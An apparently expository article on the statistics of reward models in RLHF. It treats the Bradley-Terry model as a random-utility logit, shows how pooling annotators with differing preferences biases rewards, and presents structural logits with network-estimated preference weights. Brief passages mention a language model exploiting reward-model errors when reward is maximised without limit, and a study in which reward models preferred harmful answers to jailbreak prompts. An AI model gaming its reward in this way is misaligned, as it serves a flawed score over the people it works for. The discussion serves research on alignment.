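# Random-utility models with flexible heterogeneity for measuring annotator disagreement in AI feedback

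## What does a reward model assume about the people who train it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for tact, but most people can say which of two replies is more tactful. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Within post-training, RLHF mostly handles style and what the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

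The judgements come from annotators, some of them contractors hired by data companies and others ordinary users who click on the answer they prefer. A simple, decades-old statistical model of how people choose links these judgements to the finished system, and it relies on an assumption about the annotators.

### From a comparison to a reward

An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, perhaps for its accuracy,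 its fuller detail or its cautious tone, but the comparison alone doesn't show the reason.

Some interfaces also let annotators rate how strongly they prefer one answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties from Anthropic's early work. In that work, as in other projects, the developers reduced the ratings to a winner and a loser before training. The winner may still be a poor answer, since it only has to be better than the loser.

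Developers then fit a reward model to these pairs. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

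−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The penalty for a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, r = η·φ, where φ is the list of features and η the list of weights. The reward gap between answers A and B is then η·(φ(A) − φ(B)), and Liu and colleagues point out that fitting η is a logistic regression on feature differences. In a language model, the features are unnamed internal quantities, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 4,096 of them. Developers normally train the features along with the weights, but the logic of the regression stays the same.

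The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward is only an approximation, maximising it without limit produces a language model that exploits its errors. Developers therefore maximise the expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's answer probabilities are from those of a reference model, usually the one they started from.

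Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. The answer probabilities π* that maximise the penalised reward have an exact form: the reference probability π_ref times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(π*/π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can train the language model on the comparisons in one step. This removes the separate reward model but keeps the model of human choice and its assumptions about annotators.

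### Where the formula comes from

Economists arrived at the same formula by thinking about commuters. In a random-utility model, a person attaches a utility to each option and picks the highest. The utility has a systematic part V, which the analyst models, and a noise part ε, which the analyst treats as random. For two answers:

U(A) = V(A) + ε(A) and U(B) = V(B) + ε(B)

The person picks A when ε(B) < ε(A) + x, where x = V(A) − V(B). To get a probability, the analyst has to say how the noise behaves. Suppose the two noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (also known as the type I extreme-value distribution), for which the chance of a value below e is exp(−e^(−e)). Fix ε(A) at some value e and write t = e^(−e). The chance that ε(B) is small enough is then exp(−t·e^(−x)), and averaging over all values of ε(A) leaves a short integral:

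P(A preferred to B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t·e^(−x)) · exp(−t) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = σ(V(A) − V(B))

This is the logit, and for pairs it is exactly Bradley-Terry, with the reward as the systematic utility. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) make the same identification in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The Gumbel assumption is partly a convenience, since normal noise would give a different curve, the probit, but it also has some theoretical basis. Train (2003) reports in *Logit* that the psychologist Duncan Luce first derived the formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice probabilities, without any noise terms, and that the economist Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that logit probabilities imply extreme-value noise.

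The derivation implies that comparisons cannot determine a reward's zero point or its unit. Heiss (2002), in *Structural choice analysis with nested logit models*, states both limits for random-utility models in general. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice, so a reward of 3 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. Multiplying every utility, noise included, by the same positive number also changes no choice.

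The second limit is easier to see with the size of the noise written in. If μ is large when noise is small, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(μ·(V(A) − V(B))).

Econometricians call μ the scale. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that the data identify only the product of the scale and each weight in V, so analysts usually set μ to 1, but the scale still affects choices. A person with a utility gap of two and twice the usual noise picks the better answer 73% of the time, the same as a person with a gap of one and the usual noise. As μ approaches zero, the chance of picking either answer approaches 50%, however strongly the person feels. A reward model therefore measures a difference in utility relative to the noise.

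### One utility function for everyone

In McFadden's version, the analyst records some attributes of each person, such as age or income. The systematic utility V depends on the option and those attributes, so it is the same for everybody who shares them, according to the Nobel Prize (2018) website's account of his work. The usual reward model keeps the logit but drops the attributes. Each row of its training data contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with no information about the person who chose.

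A pooled reward model is a single reward function fitted to all annotators' comparisons together. Interpreted as a random-utility model, it assumes that all annotators share one utility function and differ only by noise. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes this using a "public" utility, which is the same for everyone, and a "private" utility, which is random and particular to each person. The public utility determines which answer most people prefer, and the distribution of the private utility determines how large that majority is.

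The Nobel Prize account contrasts two readings of this noise. Psychologists treated individual choice as probabilistic, so the same person may choose differently when given the same pair twice. McFadden treated each person's choice as fixed and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know about the person and the options. Suppose 73 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A. On the psychologists' reading, each annotator might lean towards A and pick it about three times in four. On McFadden's, 73 people might always want A and 27 might always want B. If each annotator sees the pair once, both situations produce the same data, and a pooled reward model fitted to that pair gives the same one-point gap. The difference matters to a developer because A is the better answer for everyone in the first case, while about a quarter of the people would be better off with B in the second.

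*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) argues that pooling has a political consequence when annotators differ, because it weighs people against one another in a way that depends on who happened to be in the sample and on the loss function. Rawat adds that DPO has the same problem, since it changes how the reward enters training but doesn't settle whose preferences count. Pooling can also bias the fitted rewards, but the assumption that annotators share the same preferences matters even when the average is right.

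### Two distinctions about how people differ

Observed heterogeneity is a difference in preference that goes with a characteristic the analyst has recorded. For example, Heiss uses a survey of 210 people on non-business trips between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, who could go by car, train, bus or plane. The survey recorded household income, and in his estimates travellers with higher incomes tended to prefer the plane. Unobserved heterogeneity is a difference in preference that doesn't go with any recorded characteristic. If two travellers have the same income but one is afraid of flying, and the survey has no question about fear, the difference between them is unobserved. The distinction depends on what the survey records, so adding a question about fear could make this difference observed.

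The plain logit handles differences between people poorly when their records don't explain those differences. In his lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Greene calls it "Insufficiently heterogeneous". One common remedy is the mixed logit, which treats each person's weights as draws from a distribution across people, so it can show that people with identical records differ.

The other distinction is between taste and scale. Someone who orders tea in a café when her friends order coffee has a different taste from theirs. A friend who likes coffee as much as the others do, but is on the phone and points at the menu without looking, has the same taste but a smaller scale, meaning her choices are more random. Over many visits, both will order less coffee than the rest of the table, though only the first prefers tea.

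Noise and taste affect an annotator's estimated weights differently. Suppose a typical annotator's choices give a weight of 2 to accuracy and 1 to brevity. A hurried annotator with the same taste but twice the noise will show weights of 1 and 0.5, so accuracy still counts twice as much as brevity. An annotator with a different taste might show 1 and 2. Because noise scales all the weights equally, their ratios are a safer guide to taste than the weights themselves. Uniformly small weights remain ambiguous, because we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether people care little or click carelessly.

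### What "structural" means

The fitted weights can be called tastes only if they describe something about people, which is roughly what econometricians mean when they call a model structural. In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) aim to estimate the basic parameters of a fully specified model of behaviour, parameters that stay the same when the environment changes. They contrast this with "reduced-form" work, which can measure the effect of one thing on another without specifying how people decide. In the travel example, the weight on travel time is such a parameter. If it really describes how much people dislike an hour on the road, an analyst can use it to predict what they would do if the train became an hour faster. Low and Meghir, in *The use of structural models in econometrics*, see answering such questions about untried policies as the main benefit of structural models.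 The equivalent for AI feedback would be to predict how annotators would choose between kinds of answers they have not yet seen.

Galiani and Pantano name two assumptions behind this: the analyst has the person's goal right, and the person succeeds in picking the best option for that goal. Either assumption can fail with annotators. An annotator who is paid by the task may choose whatever gets him to the next task soonest. One who values accuracy but cannot spot factual errors may reward confident mistakes, so that the weight on "accuracy" measures how accurate an answer looks. In Rawat's view, ordinary reward models identify reward differences only up to a normalisation, and only over the range of answers that annotators compared. He argues that without a structural interpretation, they are no basis for judging people's welfare.

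A structural model can still let people differ. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, start from a model with fixed parameters θ and turn them into flexible functions of each person's recorded characteristics. Applied to annotators with characteristics z, this gives a logit with preference parameters θ(z), or a structural logit for short. The characteristics have to change these parameters, which are the weights annotators put on features of an answer. Adding an annotator's age directly to the reward would not change the predicted choice, because the same number would enter the scores of both answers and cancel. Age can matter if older annotators put a different weight on, say, brevity.

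No published study appears to have fitted exactly this model to AI feedback, so the case for it rests on theory, closely related models and what researchers know about annotators. If developers recorded their annotators' characteristics and let the preference parameters vary with them, which disagreements would they find that a pooled reward model treats as noise? Which would they still miss, because the annotators who disagree have the same records, or because the records are missing or wrong?

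## What exactly does a single averaged reward model hide?

Suppose annotators compare two answers, A and B, and A contains a joke. For 70% of them, the joke makes A better than B by one unit of utility. The other 30% find the joke insulting, and for them A is worse by five units. The average utility gap is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, which favours B.

A pooled reward model comes out the other way. Its training data contain choices, and each person's utility gap has already become a choice probability before any averaging happens. People who like the joke pick A 73.1% of the time, and people who find it insulting pick it 0.7% of the time. Together they give

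P(A preferred to B) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 ≈ 0.514

A reward gap of about +0.055 reproduces this probability, so the reward model scores A slightly higher. If everyone shared the average utility gap of −0.8, they would choose A only 31% of the time. More data from the same population would not correct the error, because it comes from averaging probabilities instead of utilities.

The table below varies how much the minority dislikes A and keeps everything else the same.

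| Minority's utility gap | Average utility gap | Chance that A wins | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.374 |
| −3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.104 |
| −5 | −0.8 | 51.4% | 0.055 |
| −50 | −14.3 | 51.2% | 0.047 |

When the disagreement is mild, the fitted gap is close to the average gap, because the logistic curve is almost straight around zero. The curve flattens further out, so strong dislikes look alike. Someone with a gap of −5 rejects A almost every time, and a dislike ten times as strong barely changes the choices. Once the people who like the joke make up more than 68.4% of annotators, A gets a positive reward however much the others hate it, because those people's choices alone give A more than half of the total (0.684 × 0.731 ≈ 0.5).

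An average utility of −0.8 makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for every annotator. Comparisons cannot guarantee this when some annotators choose more noisily than others. The theoretical results on average utility below mostly assume that all annotators share one scale, which avoids the problem.

### Why strong preferences count least

The same bias appears when preferences are weights on features of an answer. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, in *The Sign Estimator* (2026), show that the standard method can give weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. The weighting has an exact form in one convenient case, where the feature differences x = φ(A) − φ(B) follow a standard normal distribution. Person i has weights θᵢ and picks A with probability σ(θᵢ·x), but the pooled model has to use a single set of weights, θ̂, for everyone.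 At the best fit, predicted and actual choices agree in this sense:

E[x·σ(θ̂·x)] = E[x·σ(θᵢ·x)]

By Stein's lemma, the average of a normal x times a function of x equals the average slope of that function. Applying this to both sides gives

w(θ̂)·θ̂ = E[w(θᵢ)·θᵢ], where w(θ) = E[σ′(θ·x)]

The pooled estimate is proportional to a weighted mean of the weights that individual people put on the features. Each person's influence on that mean, w, is the average slope of the logistic curve over the choices they face. The slope is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of picking A. It is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.20 when P is 73% and 0.007 when P is 99.3%, so people whose choices are nearly certain have the least influence. If two people care about the same features in the same proportions, but one cares five times as strongly (with weights of length five instead of one), the stronger one has only about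 36% of the other's influence. That person therefore pulls the estimate less than twice as hard as the other, instead of five times as hard.

A single pooled reward model can favour a trait that annotators don't favour on average. Suppose half the annotators put a weight of 2 on accuracy and −1 on brevity, while the other half put 0 on accuracy and 1 on brevity. The average weights are then 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. But the annotators who like long, accurate answers have stronger preferences, so they have less influence on the pooled estimate, which gives brevity about 23% of the weight of accuracy. A language model trained on this reward would learn to be brief, even though the annotators are on average indifferent to length.

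Disagreement does not always distort the pooled model's ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the model ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and equally distributed for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. The ranking can differ from average utility when some answers divide people much more than others, as the joke does.

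### A reward model as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe what the pooled model computes in general. Their result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as the annotator's identity. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer. The reason lies in how the fit works. With plenty of data, each answer's predicted wins have to match its actual wins:

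Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The left-hand side increases with the reward r(a) and the right-hand side increases with the answer's Borda count, so answers with a higher Borda count get higher rewards.

The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count, a voting rule, can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and all of them choose without noise. A beats each rival with 60% of the vote, so its average win rate is 60%. B's average is 70%, because it wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, though it would have ranked A first if C had not been in the dataset.

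Annotators could exploit this. If the supporters of A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

Their work also explains how the strength of people's preferences gets lost. Each person contributes to an answer's Borda count by its percentile when all the answers are ranked by that person's own utility, so a slight favourite counts as much as a strong one. They illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Low-income users need the information badly, but the majority's mild annoyance outweighs their need, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

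This isn't always a defect. In the example with three answers, B is everyone's first or second choice, and many people would call it the fairer winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. But developers who use a pooled model have chosen a voting rule, even if they didn't intend to.

### The limits of anonymous choices

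Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility from the same data for every population, even with unlimited comparisons. In their setting people choose without noise, so multiplying one group's utilities by ten changes the average without changing anyone's choices.

Random choices carry more information, because people with weak preferences are less consistent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this helps. They assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a common scale μ. They then define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may end up with half of what was possible. If each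 person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(μ/2) · (1 + e^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ))

when the number of possible answers is large. At μ = 1, where even the strongest possible preference decides a choice only 73% of the time, the bound is a harmless 1.08. At μ = 5, where it decides 99.3% of choices, the bound is about 2.5.

The proof builds a population in which every answer beats every other answer exactly half the time. With μ = 5, suppose about 20% of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority's strong preference for the special answer balances the majority's weak preference against it. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20, against 0.08 for the rest, but nothing in the data distinguishes it, so with enough answers to choose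 from, any method will almost certainly miss it.

RLHF does worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues find that, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about μ for large μ, twice the minimum. With a limit on how far the model may move, the worst case grows exponentially in μ. In the example behind that result, annotators mostly compare answers a and b with a popular answer c, and rarely with each other. A tiny minority loves b, while everyone else slightly prefers a to b. The minority almost always chooses b over c, which raises b's win rate against c just above a's, so b gets the higher reward. The reference model hardly ever produces c, and the limit prevents the new model from producing it much more often. The new model therefore produces b, even though nearly all annotators prefer a.

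An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum. Developers look for a mix of answers that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any other permitted mix, instead of fitting a reward. No method does better by this measure when each person supplies one comparison.

These bounds describe the worst population that the theory allows, and distortion may be much lower in actual populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from real people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, a noticeable loss but far from exponential. People can disagree about coffee without taking offense, so the result may not carry over to contested political or moral questions.

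Gölz and colleagues prove the lower bound for all methods only when each person makes one comparison. With two or more comparisons per person, their proof covers only methods that avoid answers that lose every head-to-head contest. They leave open whether an elaborate method could find the special answer from patterns within each person's choices. Knowing which choices came from the same person can therefore be more useful than collecting more anonymous data.

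### Direction, strength and the fact of disagreement

A single reward can get the direction of a group's preference wrong. In the joke example, the positive reward for A is wrong for the 30% who find it insulting. A better fit could not remove this error, because any single ranking of A and B must be wrong for one of the two groups. The pooled model also makes an avoidable mistake, because its ranking contradicts the average.

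An averaged reward model can hide how strongly people prefer one response even when it gets the direction of the preference right. The people who like the joke prefer A by a full unit, but the fitted gap is 0.055. Reinforcement learning weighs rewards against the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a gap this small changes the language model's behaviour very little. A developer looking at the reward would conclude that the choice between A and B hardly matters, even though it matters to all the annotators.

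The developer may also not notice that people disagree. If each annotator judges the pair only once, a population of nearly indifferent people would produce the same 51.4% win rate.

Comparisons across many pairs do contain evidence of disagreement. In the example with A, B and C, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model can match those rates only if B and C have equal rewards, but B beats C every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues use such misfits in distributional preference learning, a method that estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of one number.

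They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic. Half of the comparisons came from annotators who judged which answer was more helpful, and half from annotators who judged which was less harmful. The method estimates how much of the variation in utility the answers themselves explain, and attributes the rest to hidden context. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. The lower figure reflects the conflict between the two criteria, even though the method had no information on which half each comparison came from.

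Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of this conflict by giving reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness data. When they scored each answer by the low end of its estimated range of scores, the rate on the combined data fell to 13% in the best case.

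This shows that a developer can find contested answers without any information about annotators. But a wide range of utilities isn't enough to identify the cause of the disagreement. In this dataset the instructions caused it, and elsewhere the cause could be values, expertise or carelessness. The developer can learn that the joke is divisive, but not who objects to it.

### Would a better average be enough?

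*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best target for a single model is the average reward across types of user, but that reaching this target requires extra information about annotators. On this view, a developer who plans to release one language model for everybody may not need to know who objects, and disagreement matters mainly because it biases the pooled estimate.

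The sign estimator of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias does not need that information if preferences have a certain symmetry. It changes one step in training a reward model, replacing the usual loss, which penalises errors in the predicted probability of a choice, with a count of how often the model picks the wrong winner. In *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, a talk on the joint work, Farias (2026) calls it a repurposing of the maximum score estimator, developed by the econometrician Charles Manski. This count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so in practice the team uses a smooth approximation and sharpens it during training.

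Symmetry here means that for every person whose weights differ from the average in one direction, there is another whose weights differ equally in the opposite direction. Let m be the average utility gap for a pair of answers, and take two such people, with gaps m + e and m − e. Their combined chance of picking A is

σ(m + e) + σ(m − e) = 1 + σ(m + e) − σ(e − m),

which is above 1 exactly when m is positive. The majority therefore always picks the answer with the higher average utility, and a model that predicts the majority's choices ranks answers correctly. The annotators who differ over accuracy and brevity meet this condition, so the sign estimator would correctly give brevity no weight.

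The sign estimator would still get the joke wrong, because it follows the majority, which picks A. The population is lopsided: the 70% who like the joke are 1.8 units above the average, and the 30% who dislike it are 4.2 units below. The method's assumption rules out a small group with much stronger feelings than everyone else, as in the Pell Grant example, which is the case where people worry most about averaging. Farias describes the assumption as relatively mild, which may be fair for tastes that spread evenly around a centre.

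For an earlier version of the paper, the team tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, or "digital twins". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played each twin based on one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. It estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. From these probabilities, the researchers calculated each twin's weights on 2,880 features and treated the mean of those weights as the truth. With standard RLHF, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 63 degrees, and the estimate ranked 12% of pairs differently from the true average. The sign estimator reduced these figures to 41 degrees and 8%.

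That is a clear improvement, but 41 degrees is still a large error, and disagreements among 200 people simulated by one language model may not resemble those among real people. The 2026 version adds tests on real human feedback, and there too the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that explicitly model groups of users. Accurate prediction doesn't prove that the estimate matches average utility, since nobody can observe real annotators' utilities.

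Response times might deal with lopsided populations. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a psychological model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. The evidence reaches the threshold sooner when the preference is strong, so a quick rejection suggests a strong dislike. They prove that one choice and one response time from each anonymous person are enough to recover the average utility, even if preferences aren't distributed symmetrically, provided that everyone has the same threshold.

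On 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, this method reached a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the average preference (1 is a perfect match), compared with about 0.993 for the standard model. The gain was small because the standard model was already very close. Choosing between sums of money also takes little reading, whereas with two long AI answers, much of the recorded time would be reading time. Cautious annotators would also take longer regardless of their preferences.

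Even a perfect average would hide the annotators' disagreement. In the joke example, it would give A a reward gap of −0.8, and the developer would drop A without learning that 70% of people prefer it. Averaging also limits what the system can achieve. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. Any fixed mix of the two answers yields an average utility of 0.5, while a system that knows each user's type can give everyone a utility of 1.

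Their own method, which learns a separate mix of answers for each group that developers name in advance, lowered the worst group's distortion in the coffee test from 1.28 to 1.08. The possible gain depends on the groups. If almost all members of a group share a favourite answer and the system is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case bound is the same as for a single mix used for everyone.

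## How does a logit with flexible preference parameters work?

Brodkey and colleagues' group-based method requires developers to name the groups in advance, but developers often don't know which groups matter. Age might matter only among people without a degree, for example, or only after 50. In a structural logit, developers don't have to guess, because a neural network estimates how the weights annotators put on features of an answer depend on the annotators' recorded characteristics. The rest of the model is an ordinary logit, so its output is still a list of these weights.

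### From fixed weights to a function

Farrell and colleagues, who released their method in 2020 and revised it in June 2026, start from a model with a loss function ℓ(y, t, θ). Here y is the outcome, t contains the variables whose effect the analyst wants to know, and θ is a fixed list of parameters. For a comparison of two answers, y is 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B, t is the feature difference φ(A) − φ(B), and θ is the list of weights. The loss is the one that trains an ordinary reward model:

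ℓ(y, t, θ) = −y·log σ(θ·t) − (1 − y)·log(1 − σ(θ·t))

A pooled model uses the single θ with the lowest average loss. The structural logit instead uses the function θ(z) of annotator characteristics that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, tᵢ, θ(zᵢ)).

Each weight means the same as before, but now describes people of type z instead of everybody. Two annotators with the same z always get the same weights, a restriction that the mixed logit relaxes.

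Suppose the fitted weight on brevity is 0.5 − 0.02·max(0, age − 40). A 30-year-old has a weight of 0.5, a 50-year-old 0.3 and a 65-year-old 0. The analyst didn't have to specify in advance that the decline starts at 40.

### Through the network and back

The network's hidden layers take z as input. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero, which is why the brevity example has a "max". Several layers of nodes can represent interactions, such as an effect of age only among people without a degree.

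The parameter layer comes next, with one output for each weight in θ(z). The final model layer multiplies these weights by the feature differences, applies the logistic function and computes the loss from the annotator's actual choice. The feature differences enter only here. A standard prediction network would take in z and t together and produce a probability, and no part of it would correspond to a weight on accuracy. According to Farrell and colleagues, switching from the standard design to theirs takes only a few extra lines of code.

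Training works backwards from the loss. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

∂ℓ/∂θ = (σ(θ·t) − y)·t.

Suppose the current weights for a 65-year-old annotator are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity. Answer A is one unit more accurate than B but two units less brief, so t = (1, −2). The utility gap is 1 − 1 = 0, so the predicted chance of A is 50%. The annotator picks A. The gradient is (0.5 − 1)·(1, −2) = (−0.5, 1), and training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which increases the weight on accuracy and reduces the weight on brevity. A step of 0.1 would change the weights to 1.05 and 0.4 and raise the predicted chance of A to 56%.

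In an ordinary logit, the calculation stops there, because the analyst adjusts θ directly. In the structural logit, θ(z) depends on the coefficients w inside the hidden layers, so the gradient continues through them by the chain rule:

∂ℓ/∂w = (∂θ(z)/∂w)ᵀ · (σ(θ(z)·t) − y)·t

Changing w also changes the estimated weights of other annotators, especially those with similar characteristics. This allows the model to estimate weights for a combination of characteristics that few or no annotators have, but those estimates depend heavily on annotators with similar recorded characteristics.

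Analysts can also choose which characteristics can affect which parameters. When Farrell and colleagues applied the method to loan offers, they let customers' sensitivity to the interest rate vary with their demographics but not with the advertising material, which the lender had assigned at random. The general inclination to apply for a loan could vary with both. A developer could fix the weight on accuracy for everyone and let only the weights on style vary.

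### How much data does this take?

Farrell and colleagues' first theorem gives an upper limit on the error in θ(z). It assumes a random sample of n observations in which all variables are bounded. The true weights θ*(z) must also be bounded, and they must be identified, meaning that no other function fits the population equally well. Near θ*(z), a small change in the weights must change the loss only a little, and the expected loss must rise roughly in proportion to the squared distance from θ*(z). Each weight must also be a smooth function of the continuous characteristics, with p bounded derivatives.

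Let d_c be the number of continuous characteristics. The theorem uses a network whose depth grows in proportion to log n and whose width grows in proportion to n^(d_c/(4p + 2d_c)). If n is large enough, then with probability 1 − e^(−δ) the mean squared error of each estimated weight function is at most

C · ( n^(−2p/(2p + d_c)) · log⁴ n + δ/n ),

where C doesn't depend on n. Apart from the logarithm, no method can achieve a faster rate under these assumptions.

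The number of answer features doesn't appear in the exponent of the convergence rate. The logit already specifies how features turn into choices, so the data are needed only to estimate how the weights vary with z. The number of yes-or-no characteristics doesn't appear in the exponent either and affects only the constant C. An unstructured network has to learn the effect of characteristics and features together, so its rate generally depends on the number of both.

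Suppose there are two continuous characteristics and ten continuous features, and p = 2. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data for the structured network and 256 times as much for the unstructured one.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. C depends on the number of weights, so thousands of features would still require a lot of data. Adding characteristics also sharply slows learning. With ten continuous characteristics, halving the error takes 128 times as much data, even with the structure. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this and note that researchers may have to assume a simpler pattern, for example that only a few characteristics matter.

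The assumption of a random sample also fits AI feedback poorly. An annotator who makes 500 comparisons has only one age, so her comparisons provide much less information about the effect of age than one comparison each from 500 people.

Identification is also more demanding than in a pooled model, where everyone shares the same weights. For a logit with flexible preference parameters, the feature differences have to vary enough within every type of person. If annotators over 60 saw only pairs in which each extra unit of accuracy came with one less unit of brevity, then weights of (1, 0) and (2, 1) on accuracy and brevity would predict exactly the same choices for them. Showing more varied pairs to younger annotators would distinguish these weights in a pooled model, but not in the flexible one.

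### Why keep the logit at all?

Farrell and colleagues argue that an analyst couldn't recover the individual weights from a neural network trained on characteristics and features together, without a formula for the choices. A developer might still prefer such a network because neural networks are good at prediction. Some theoretical results also suggest that certain deep networks can learn as fast as a correctly structured model without having the structure imposed. Farrell and colleagues use the loan data to show what else can go wrong with this approach.

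The data come from a field experiment in South Africa, where a lender mailed offers of short-term loans at randomly chosen interest rates. Farrell and colleagues use a sample of 40,507 customers and 46 different rates, in which 2,371 customers applied. For this demonstration, they ignore differences between customers and ask only how the chance of applying depends on the rate. The task should suit machine learning well because it has only two variables, tens of thousands of observations and random assignment.

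They fitted random forests, neural networks and a logit with just an intercept and a slope. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the data into ranges and predicts a constant within each. With default settings, the forest's demand curve was implausibly jagged, but a smoother forest, two neural networks and the logit all produced believable curves within the range of rates the lender had offered.

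Farrell and colleagues then extended the curves to rates of up to 200%. The forest's curve was flat beyond the highest observed rate, because each tree predicts the same constant from there on. If the same number of people apply however high the rate, revenue grows without limit and the best rate is infinite. The smaller neural network had closely matched the logit within the data, but it implied very different demand and revenue outside the data, and only the logit gave a sensible best rate.

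An analyst therefore can't rely on a good fit within the data to decide which model to trust outside it. Nobody was offered a 200% loan, so the example doesn't show that the logit's prediction for one was right. Farrell and colleagues accept that extrapolation always rests on assumptions, and argue that an analyst should choose them deliberately instead of letting an algorithm determine them.

Better evidence comes from studies of how people choose between lotteries, where researchers could check the predictions. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) fits models of these choices to data from some domains and tests them on data from others. Economic models transferred more reliably than two popular black-box algorithms. The survey *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds that the black-box algorithms predicted better within a domain,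 and that the economic model did better precisely when the new data involved different lotteries.

Reward models have the same problem, because reinforcement learning searches for answers that score higher than those the annotators compared. An unstructured network may well be the better tool for a developer who only wants to predict choices between familiar kinds of answers.

### Interaction terms, splines and forests

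Economists let weights vary across people long before they used neural networks. They usually add interaction terms, which multiply a feature of an option by a characteristic of the person. For example, the weight on brevity could be a + b·age, where a and b are ordinary logit parameters. Ten features and eight characteristics give 80 interaction terms, and allowing each pair of characteristics to have a joint effect on each weight adds another 280.

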